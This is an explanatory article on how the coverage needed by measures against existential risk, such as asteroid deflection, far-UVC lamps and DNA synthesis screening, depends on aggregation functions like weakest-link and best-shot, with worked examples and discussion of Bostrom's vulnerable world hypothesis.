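# How widely measures against existential risk must be deployed, and how this affects which to fund

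## What are the scale and reach of a risk-reduction measure?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. A risk-reduction measure is any action, technology, rule or institution meant to lower such a risk. Measures differ greatly in how many people, firms or governments must take part before they do much good. A funder who overlooks this can choose badly, because a grant that would complete one project might barely start another.

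In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deflected a small asteroid called Dimorphos by crashing into it. Dimorphos was no danger to Earth, but if a later mission deflected an asteroid that was on a collision course with Earth, that one project would protect everyone, and nobody outside it would have to do anything.

Far-UVC lamps disinfect the air in public buildings with ultraviolet light at wavelengths of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres. This light inactivates airborne viruses and bacteria, and has done negligible damage to human skin in the studies so far. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (2024) describes the effect on airborne virus in an occupied room. Each lamp cleans the air only in its own room, so lamps would have to be installed in a great many schools, offices and stations before they could do much to slow a pandemic.

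Another measure is a rule requiring every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. These firms make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends them. To screen an order, a firm checks the sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. The number of firms is manageable. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts it at roughly 200 worldwide for gene-length DNA. But a single firm that does not screen may serve a buyer whom all the others have turned away.

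Measures differ in how widely they must be deployed before they work. The spacecraft needs one willing agency, the lamps need many building owners, and the DNA rule needs most of an industry, perhaps all of it.

### Scale, reach and coverage

Existential risk covers more than extinction, which affects what a measure has to achieve. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that extinction alone is too narrow a test. She lists other outcomes, including a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves the survivors at subsistence level permanently, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. A well-stocked shelter might prevent extinction but be useless against such a regime. Lives saved are also a poor proxy for existential risk reduced. For example, lamps that only reduced seasonal influenza would save many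 lives but barely change the probability of an existential catastrophe.

Deployment scale is the absolute size of a measure in use, such as the number of lamps, sites, staff or dollars. Reach is the set of people, places, firms or states whose behaviour or exposure the measure changes. Coverage is reach expressed as a share of all relevant actors, so a measure that reaches n of N actors has a coverage of 100 × n/N per cent.

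A coverage curve plots the remaining probability of catastrophe against a measure's coverage, from 0 to 100 per cent. The curve may fall steadily, or stay nearly flat and then drop. IFP gives an example of the second shape, from a model of an attacker who tries to buy dangerous DNA. In the model, the risk barely falls when the share of suppliers that screen orders rises from 10 to 20 per cent, but it falls quickly once the share passes 50 to 60 per cent. Nobody has observed such a curve in the real world. The shape varies between measures and depends largely on the aggregation function, the rule by which the efforts of many actors combine into a shared level of protection.

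A measure's reach includes both the people or institutions whose behaviour it changes and the people whose exposure to risk it changes, and these groups can differ enormously in size. Deflecting an asteroid changes the behaviour of one space agency and the exposure of some eight billion people. Behaviour is relevant to how widely others must adopt a measure, and exposure to whom it protects.

A measure can also have a small scale but a wide reach, or the reverse. Suppose that one large DNA supplier hires five people to screen its orders. The deployment is tiny, but it affects every laboratory that buys from the firm, which could be thousands. Now suppose that a government spends a billion dollars on a bunker with room for a hundred people. The deployment is huge, but it directly reaches only those hundred. If they could rebuild a civilisation, the bunker could be worth far more than its reach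 suggests. The real figures for DNA screening are nearly as lopsided. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

More equipment does not always bring more protection. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (2026) reports a six-month trial in long-term care homes, some with lamps only in common rooms and others with lamps in residents' rooms as well. Both groups had fewer infections that led to hospital treatment, but the association was stronger in the homes with lamps only in common rooms. The researchers did not assign homes at random, so differences between the homes may explain the pattern. Still, it would be rash to infer the level of protection from the number of lamps.

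A rule's reach can be wider or narrower than its legal scope. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may well screen all of them, but nothing requires it to.

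The policy may also change behaviour abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions on market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, since foreign firms want American customers. IFP describes one such case, a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. A single firm is weak evidence of how many others would follow.

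The reach of a measure is easy to confuse with the size of the problem. A danger to the whole world does not always require a measure that involves the whole world, as the asteroid case shows. Conversely, an accident in a single laboratory may start as a local problem, but preventing it may still require everyone who works there to follow the procedures every day.

Cost is one way to state a measure's deployment scale, but by itself it doesn't show how many actors the measure reaches. According to a study that IFP cites, checking the identity and legitimacy of a DNA customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with the help of AI. For a hypothetical supplier with 10,000 customers, the bill would fall from $140,400 to $11,800, but the supplier would still be checking the same 10,000 customers. Lower costs might persuade other firms to start screening, which would raise coverage, but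 showing this would require evidence about those firms' decisions.

### Broad and targeted interventions

The distinction between broad and targeted interventions comes from a debate about how best to influence the distant future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead set it out in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Broad approaches, he writes, "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted ones aim at more specific effects. His example of a very broad approach is better education for talented young people, and his example of a very targeted one is stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with something like teaching children to be good stewards of the future in between. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described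 the choice as one between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

People soon used "broad" and "narrow" to mean several different things. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, tried to separate these meanings by drawing the chain of causes between an intervention and its intended result. A "narrow" intervention might have few paths to its result, a short path, a path that works in only one possible future, or a path with many weak links. An intervention can have one of these properties without the others. A reply to Wiblin's post proposed using "broad" and "narrow" only for the number of paths, and "direct" and "indirect" for their length.

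The number of paths is the most useful of these meanings for comparing measures. A broad intervention is meant to help through many causal paths, such as better institutions, and a targeted intervention through one or a few specified paths. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives promoting peace as a broad example, since peace could lower existential risk in countless ways. Its narrow example is handing out bed nets, which save lives only by keeping mosquitoes off people.

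The classification is not always clear-cut. Wiblin puts a bed-net charity among the *broader* interventions because he takes its goal to be general human empowerment. The nets are the same in both accounts and only the goal differs, so the classification depends on an intervention's purpose as well as the intervention itself. Many plans would also be classified differently at different stages. Lobbying for a new education policy must first pass through one bottleneck, the change in the law, but its benefits may then spread along many paths.

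Whether an intervention is targeted or broad doesn't determine how widely it must be deployed. Asteroid deflection and DNA screening are both targeted, since each blocks a specified route to catastrophe, but asteroid deflection needs only one competent agency, while DNA screening needs suppliers across the world. Broad interventions vary just as much. Better forecasting methods could help a government with many kinds of future dangers even if only a few dozen officials ever used them, whereas an attempt to improve the moral values of the next generation would have to reach a large part of that generation. Funders who take "targeted" to mean small may therefore overlook that a project has to succeed in several countries.

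### Naming the unit

A coverage figure is meaningful only if its unit is stated. The unit may be people, buildings, firms, states or devices, and the same facts can give very different percentages depending on which is counted.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ten largest of 200 DNA suppliers take 90 per cent of all orders, and that only those ten screen. Coverage is then 90 per cent of orders but 5 per cent of firms, and an attacker could still order from the other 190. If the firms are all about equally easy to find, the share of firms that screen is a better guide to security than the share of orders screened, which better indicates how many honest customers the checks affect. IFP uses the share of firms in its target for 2030, which is that more than 80 per cent of the companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory)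 screen both orders and customers.

The measured reach of screening also changes if we count states. China has about 33 per cent of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, the United States 25 per cent and the European Union 11 per cent. If all three made screening compulsory and their firms complied, the rules would cover about 70 per cent of suppliers but only 15 per cent of United Nations member states (29 of 193). For lamps, the hours people spend breathing shared air are a better unit than the number of buildings, because they are closer to what matters for infection and people do not spread their time evenly over buildings. Fitting lamps in the most crowded tenth of a city's buildings could cover much more than a tenth of those hours.

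Sometimes the unit that carries the equipment differs from the unit whose behaviour changes. IFP gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. In the cities that introduced it, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. Coverage of potential thieves must have been far higher, since any car they looked at might have had the device.

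Devices pose a separate problem because old ones stay in use. The new American policy requires benchtop synthesisers to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that this requirement applies only to new machines and leaves the many already in laboratories open to misuse, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not oblige them to. Coverage could therefore reach 100 per cent of manufacturers while most of the machines in use still printed DNA without screening.

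The number of firms a measure must reach can also change. Researchers have become better at assembling long DNA from short fragments, called oligonucleotides, and Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, conclude that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds much of this field. Up to five times as many firms make the short fragments as make gene-length DNA, so if there are 200 gene-length suppliers, as many as a thousand firms may make the fragments. If 160 of the 200 screened, coverage would be 80 per cent, close to the target. If screening then had to cover a thousand firms, coverage would fall to 16 per cent even if all 160 kept screening.

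## How does total risk change as more actors adopt a measure?

How much safer a measure makes the world depends on the aggregation function as well as on coverage. Under some functions, 80 per cent coverage gives about 80 per cent of the protection of full coverage. Under others, it gives almost none, and under others still, the first adopter alone provides as much protection as full coverage would.

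The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the three basic functions in a 1983 article on public goods. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and a lower risk of human extinction is about as pure an example as there is. Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of everyone's contributions, which is what economists had usually assumed.

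### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Let xᵢ be the effort that actor i makes, and X the level of protection that all the actors share. The three functions are:

- Summation: X = Σxᵢ, the total of all efforts.
- Weakest-link: X = min xᵢ, the smallest effort.
- Best-shot: X = max xᵢ, the largest effort.

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island with no government, where each landowner builds the stretch of dyke along his own shore. If the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so everyone's safety depends on the owner who built least. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, explains all three functions with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on its builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over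 the lowest part, safety depends on the minimum. If the city has several walls, one inside another, safety depends on the highest one.

Suppose three actors make efforts of 2, 5 and 9 units. Protection is 16 in the summation case, 2 in the weakest-link case and 9 in the best-shot case. If one actor adds a unit, protection in the summation case rises to 17, whichever actor it is. In the weakest-link case it rises to 3 if the first actor adds the unit, and otherwise stays at 2. In the best-shot case it rises to 10 if the unit comes from the third actor, who is already doing the most, and otherwise stays at 9.

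A real problem may not fit any of these exactly. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in the original article, gives a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, and give each one a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If w₁ is 1 and all the others are 0, only the smallest effort counts, which is the weakest-link case. Weights that fall gradually from w₁ onwards give an intermediate case in which the smallest effort matters most but the others still matter a little. For example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 would give a protection of 6.75. An extra unit of effort would add 1 if it came from the first actor, 0.5 from the second and 0.25 from the third.

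Economists call this a "weaker-link" good. The opposite is a "better-shot" good, where the largest effort matters most but smaller ones still help. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that these two milder forms fit international problems better than the extreme ones. Their examples of weaker-link goods include eradicating pests, protecting networked computers from viruses and enforcing treaties against smuggling. They cite Salk's and Sabin's polio vaccines as an example of better-shot goods, because the world gained from having both, whichever was better.

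They illustrate the difference with two countries that can each contribute up to two units. In their weaker-link example, both countries enjoy a benefit of 2 when the first has contributed one unit and the second nothing. The benefit rises to 4 if the second country then contributes a unit, but only to 3 if the first contributes another. In their better-shot example, the benefit starts at 4 and rises more if the first country contributes another unit (to 7) than if the second contributes one (to 6).

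### What one more adopter is worth

Many measures are nearly all-or-nothing. For example, a firm either screens its orders or does not. For such measures, it is useful to ask how much protection the next adopter adds, given how many have already adopted. The table shows this for four actors, with illustrative figures given as percentages of the protection that all four would provide together.

| Case | First adopter | Second | Third | Fourth |
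|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Weakest-link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Weaker-link | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Threshold (three of four) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Better-shot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Best-shot | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker-link row follows from Hirshleifer's formula, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 running from the smallest effort to the largest. Actors who have not adopted make the smallest efforts, so they get the heaviest weights. The first adopter gets the lightest, and each later adopter gets a heavier one than the last. The coverage curve therefore falls slowly at first and fastest at the end. In the better-shot case, it falls fastest at the start and then flattens.

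In the threshold case, the curve is steepest somewhere in the middle. With vaccination, for example, an infection dies out once enough people are immune. One more adopter reduces risk a lot just below the threshold, but very little far below or above it. Real thresholds are rarely as sharp as the one in the table. For instance, the curve in IFP's model of DNA screening has a steep stretch rather than a single step.

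The best-shot row also assumes that the best effort succeeds, which funders should check. Suppose that two asteroid missions each have an 80 per cent chance of success and fail independently. The first mission cuts the chance of disaster from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, and the second cuts it to 4 per cent. The second reduction is much smaller but not negligible, so in practice this is a better-shot case.

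A grant that persuades one more firm to adopt a measure has a fairly predictable value in the summation case. In the weakest-link case, it is worth nothing unless all the other holdouts adopt the measure too. In the best-shot case, it may pay for protection the world already has.

### Who makes the effort

The aggregation function also affects how much effort people choose to make. Varian, who was interested in the reliability of computer systems, worked this out for two agents. Agent i makes an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. More effort raises P, but by less and less. Each agent tries to make this as large as possible:

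vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

An agent acting alone would add effort until the benefit of a little more effort, vᵢP′(F), equalled its cost, cᵢ. The agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, therefore wants more protection than the other.

In the summation case, this agent ends up doing everything. Once he has supplied as much as he wants, there is already more than the other agent would have provided, so the other free rides and does nothing. In the weakest-link case, neither agent can free ride, because doing less lowers his own protection. But neither has a reason to do more than the other, so the less motivated agent sets the level for both.

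Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1 − e^(−F), that a unit of effort costs either agent 1, and that a working system is worth 10 to Anna and 4 to Ben. If each acted alone, Anna would stop when the system was 90 per cent reliable, and Ben at 75 per cent. In the summation case, Anna does all the work and reliability is 90 per cent. In the weakest-link case, reliability is 75 per cent at best, because Ben will stop there and extra effort by Anna would not increase it.

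Both results fall short of what is best for Anna and Ben together. If they counted each other's benefits as well as their own, they would choose about 93 per cent in the summation case and 86 per cent in the weakest-link case. The weakest-link figure is lower because every improvement requires more effort from both of them. To get from 75 to 86 per cent, Anna might do better to pay for some of Ben's effort than to increase her own.

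Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the summation case, with the agent who has the higher ratio of benefit to cost doing all the work. That is one possible outcome, but with the numbers above Ben could instead do the work, giving 75 per cent reliability, and Anna would add nothing. She would prefer 90 per cent, but Ben's effort does not count towards hers, so she would have to pay for the whole of the better system herself. It would cost her about 2.3, and the extra 15 percentage points are worth only 1.5 to her. A mediocre project, such as a single agency's modest programme against some danger, can therefore discourage a better one.

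Varian finds that adding agents makes a system more reliable in the summation case and less reliable in the weakest-link case, if agents differ in their costs of effort and a larger group is like a larger random sample. A larger group is more likely to include an agent with very low costs and one with very high costs. The lowest-cost agent determines reliability in the summation case, and the highest-cost agent determines it in the weakest-link case. For example, if one firm in ten is careless, a random group of five firms has a 59 per cent chance of containing no careless firm, but a group of twenty has only a 12 per cent chance.

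Varian also asks what the law could do. In the summation case, a court or regulator can fine the agent who is able to prevent failure at the lowest cost, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. That agent then has the right incentive, and the others can stay idle without harm. In the weakest-link case, everyone has to make an effort. Strict liability, under which an agent pays compensation for a failure even if he was careful, does not generally achieve this, because an agent who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of care and an agent pays only if he falls below it. For DNA suppliers, this would mean liability for failing to screen properly, rather than for every misuse of their products.

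Free riding is absent in the weakest-link case, but it can appear in the milder, weaker-link form, even though the smallest contribution still matters most. Arce and Sandler give a second weaker-link example in which extra contributions bring more sharply diminishing benefits. Each unit a country contributes reduces its own payoff by 2. If both countries contributed two units, each would be 4 better off than if neither contributed. But either could raise its gain to 4.5 by cutting its own contribution to one unit while the other still contributed two. Leaving aside strategies that involve choosing at random, the only stable outcomes are the two in which one country contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing. The contributor then gains 1 and the free rider gains 3.

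### How people behave in experiments

Theory suggests that free riding should be least common in the weakest-link case and most common in the best-shot case. Several economists have tested this with volunteers playing for money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute to a public good under all three functions. In one version the players took turns, so the second knew what the first had done, and in the other they made sealed bids at the same time. When players took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three functions. With sealed bids, players only partly achieved the theoretical ideal.

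Based on Varian's model, taking turns might help in the weakest-link case. When both agents choose at once, any level of effort is stable if both choose it, from zero up to the most that the less motivated agent would accept. If each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing, and neither can improve matters alone. But an agent who goes first knows the other will match him up to a point, so he can safely choose the highest level both would accept.

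Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, found a similar pattern when groups of three competed for a prize. Each group had one "strong" player, who valued the prize more than the two "weak" players did. When only the best effort in the group counted, the strong players made most of the effort and the weak players free-rode. When only the worst effort counted, all three made similar efforts, with almost no free riding. When efforts were added together, the results fitted theory less well, because everyone put in considerably more than predicted.

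These were small groups, though, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's games had only two players. In Varian's model, a weakest-link group of identical agents can do equally well whatever its size. Real groups do not. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a weakest-link game with 14 to 16 players, and it became a standard design. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. If k is a player's own number and m is the lowest number that anyone in the group picks, the player receives

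0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k

Each player gets 1.3 if everybody picks 7 and 0.7 if everybody picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 gets only 0.1. All the players therefore want the whole group to pick 7, and nobody can gain by free riding if it does. Even so, groups of more than three usually fall quickly towards the lowest number (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013, *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*).

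The payoffs help to explain this. Choosing a number one higher costs a player 0.1 for certain and earns 0.2 if everyone else chooses at least that high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 50 per cent. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely, independently, to choose the higher number. Choosing it is then clearly worthwhile with one other player. With fifteen others, the chance that all of them choose it is only 21 per cent, so a sensible player chooses the lower number, which gives the others a good reason to do the same.

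Cartwright and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by letting one player in a group of four choose first, in public. Some groups reached high numbers this way, but most stayed low, which the researchers attributed mainly to the leaders rather than the followers. They cite other experiments in which talking beforehand, or a temporary increase in the rewards for success, reduced the failures. A laboratory game for small sums differs greatly from a negotiation between states or an industry agreeing on a standard, where people can talk for months and punish those who break their word. Still, a weakest-link measure will not necessarily spread by itself just because nobody gains from free riding. Each actor also needs good reason to believe that all the others will join in, a problem that the economist Scott Barrett has studied for treaties between states.

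### Was the island a good example?

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the economist Michael Brooks points out a flaw in the story of Anarchia. A landowner could build a dyke all the way round his own plot.

Brooks imagines a square island that two people divide down the middle. Each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square, so if they cooperate, they need four sides of dyke in all. If one of them doesn't trust the other, he can build a third side along the boundary between them and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. The neighbour can then use the boundary wall and needs only two more sides, so separate protection takes five sides instead of four. It costs more than cooperation, but it prevents one person's neglect from flooding the other.

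Brooks has similar doubts about other standard examples. A wartime convoy was supposed to be only as safe as its slowest ship, but convoys left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort because it was so fast. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. He also rejects the example of a bridge that hangs from a chain, wrongly claiming that people did not build bridges from chains. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars, and it collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, after a single bar broke.

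The objection is to the claim that the formula X = min xᵢ describes many real situations, not to the formula itself. Arce and Sandler had already made a milder point about the island, that if the ground is uneven, a higher dyke in one place may do some good even when another stretch is low. Brooks goes further and gives a practical test, which is whether an actor can protect itself without the others. For many dangers it can, though doing so has drawbacks. A country might close its borders in a pandemic that began in a careless laboratory abroad, much as the landowner builds his third wall. An existential catastrophe is by definition one that such protections fail to contain, but if some of them might work, the risk doesn't depend only on the worst actor.

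### When one failure is enough

The lesson of the dyke does not carry over to dangerous technology, at least for accidents. Even if any one of twenty laboratories could cause a global catastrophe, a safety measure is useful before all twenty adopt it, as a stylised calculation shows.

Suppose that each of twenty laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The world gets through the year only if all twenty do, and the chance of that is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 per cent. The total risk is therefore 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. Now suppose that a safety measure cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent for any laboratory that adopts it. If n laboratories adopt it, the total risk for the year is

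1 − 0.999ⁿ × 0.99²⁰⁻ⁿ

| Laboratories that adopt | Risk in one year (per cent) | Risk over ten years (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 78.9 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 66.9 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 47.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 18.1 |

The risk over one year falls by 7.7 percentage points if ten of the twenty laboratories adopt the measure, and by 16.2 if all twenty do. Half the coverage therefore gives 48 per cent of the benefit, even though a single failure is still enough to cause disaster. The first laboratory to adopt lowers the risk by 0.74 percentage points and the last by 0.88, so the last adds slightly more protection than the first, but still only a small share of the total.

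Each adopter multiplies the chance of a safe year by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, whatever the others do. When the risks are small, multiplying chances of safety is nearly the same as adding up the risks, so the twenty laboratories are close to a summation case, although they look like a weakest-link one. The dyke is different because the same sea tests every stretch at once. If the water is higher than the lowest stretch, the island floods, however high the rest is. By contrast, each laboratory has its own accidents, so making one safer prevents some of them. If a single event could test all the laboratories together, such as a flaw in software that they all use, the calculation would no longer apply.

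In the ten-year column, half coverage gives only 29 per cent of the benefit of full coverage, and the last five adopters reduce the total risk far more than the first five. This is because the invented risks are so high. When ten laboratories remain dangerous, one of them will probably cause a catastrophe within the decade anyway, so much of what the others have done makes no difference. If the risks were a hundred times smaller, half coverage would give half the benefit even over fifty years. The total risk would be 9.5 per cent with no adopters, 5.4 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with twenty. The rule of half the benefit for half the coverage is therefore a good guide as long as the total risk over the period is fairly low. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely this century has more reason to insist on nearly complete coverage.

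Even if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, universal adoption is necessary only when some further condition holds, such as a high cumulative risk or large differences in how dangerous the actors are. Suppose that one laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and nineteen others have a 0.1 per cent chance each, for a total annual risk of 11.7 per cent. Suppose also that the measure cuts any adopter's chance to a tenth of its original level. If only the nineteen safer laboratories adopt it, 95 per cent of laboratories are covered but the total risk falls only to 10.2 per cent. If only the dangerous laboratory adopts it, 5 per cent are covered and the total risk falls to 2.9 per cent.

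A funder who could identify the dangerous laboratory would need to persuade only that one. If nobody knew which it was, and ten laboratories chosen at random adopted the measure, the risk would fall on average to about 6.5 per cent, again roughly half the reduction that full adoption would achieve. In practice, however, careful laboratories are likely to adopt first and reckless ones last, if at all, so the early adopters may be those that had the least risk to remove. A campaign could therefore reach 95 per cent of laboratories and still leave most of the risk in place.

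The calculations also assume that laboratories that do not adopt the measure become no more dangerous when others do. This is reasonable for accidents, since greater care at one laboratory does not cause more accidents at another. It is much less reasonable when someone is looking for a careless supplier. If ten DNA firms turn a buyer away, the buyer can try an eleventh, and this displacement can undo much of what the ten have achieved.

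## Which measures fail unless nearly everyone adopts them?

A measure needs nearly complete coverage when a single uncovered actor could cause the whole catastrophe and somebody is likely to try. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that humanity may end up in this position.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed blessings or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

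Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which an atomic bomb could be made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the imagined history, any inventive science student could soon have destroyed a city. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. They also could not have kept the method secret for long, because physicists in other countries would have rediscovered it. Bostrom thinks humanity avoided this outcome through luck rather than careful policy.

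His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
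- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, especially when states think that their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The first premise, that research will continue, is fairly safe. Bostrom thinks that stopping all research is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The premise that the urn contains a black ball is much more speculative. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The last premise, that somebody would use the black ball, rests mainly on the fact that among billions of people, even a very rare motive belongs to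 someone.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold well below existential catastrophe because he wanted to know when drastic policing might be justified, and people might accept a great deal of it to stop whole regions from being repeatedly destroyed. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened humanity's survival.

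### Who has to be covered

Of the four types of vulnerability Bostrom describes, only Type-1, or "easy nukes", calls for measures that reach practically everyone. In this type, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. One in a million would be 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If a police system monitored 99.9 per cent of the population, and the residual were no better at avoiding it than anyone else, about eight of them would remain unwatched. If each of the eight could release a pathogen that kills billions, they would almost certainly devastate civilisation, whereas with one city-destroying bomb each they would do terrible damage but probably not devastate it.

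In Type-2a, or "safe first strike", scenarios, powerful actors have strong incentives to use a weapon before their rivals do. A measure may have to reach all of these actors, but there might be only two or a handful of them. Changing the attitudes of a few states is hard, but Bostrom thinks it is easier than changing those of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", many people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. A measure that kept slightly more than half of humanity from taking it would be enough, and a few reckless individuals would make no difference. This might still be difficult, since Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income could tempt half the population.

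The remaining type, Type-0, is an accident that nobody foresees. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter, which physicists consider extremely unlikely. Wider agreement would not help, because by definition the main actors would go ahead even with perfect coordination. One cautious laboratory could help if it discovered the danger, but only if less cautious ones did not then proceed anyway.

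Bostrom sees preventive policing as the general remedy for easy weapons of mass destruction. He describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of today's cost, and it leaves out the loss of privacy and freedom. Surveillance would not deal with a safe first strike, because the states doing the watching would also be the ones tempted to attack. For that problem, Bostrom looks to stronger global governance.

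He writes that more targeted measures can still give partial protection against a limited set of black balls. In biology, these could include checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, licensing amateur biologists, and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored firms. Such measures help most in the first few years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists with particular equipment can use it, and they could give governments time to prepare something more lasting. They help least when the materials are already everywhere, like the glass and metal in his example.

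### Would halving the number of attackers halve the risk?

Bostrom argues that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to cause mass destruction, would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, even though reducing their number might seem more attractive than watching everybody. He explains this in words, and a short derivation shows where figures of this size come from.

Let N be the number of people who are willing and able to use the technology, and M the number needed to devastate civilisation. Devastation occurs if N is at least as large as M. Nobody knows M, because it depends on technologies that do not yet exist. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that M is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If M could lie anywhere from 1 to 10ᵏ, a range of k orders of magnitude, then for any N within that range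 the probability of devastation is

P = log₁₀N / k

Halving N reduces log₁₀N by about 0.30, so P falls by 0.30/k. If N starts at the top of the range, where devastation is certain, halving it removes 10 per cent of the risk for k = 3 and 5 per cent for k = 6. Halving makes a difference only if M lies between N/2 and N, which is a narrow part of a very wide range.

The same formula gives the effect of larger reductions:

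| Reduction in the number of attackers | Risk removed if k = 3 (per cent) | Risk removed if k = 6 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 33 | 17 |
| 99 per cent | 67 | 33 |
| 99.9 per cent | 100 | 50 |

Each tenfold reduction in the number of attackers lowers the risk by the same amount. With k = 6, a programme that stopped nine attackers in ten would leave 83 per cent of the risk in place, and one that stopped 999 in a thousand would leave half. On these assumptions, a measure against Type-1 dangers must reach nearly everyone to achieve most of its benefit.

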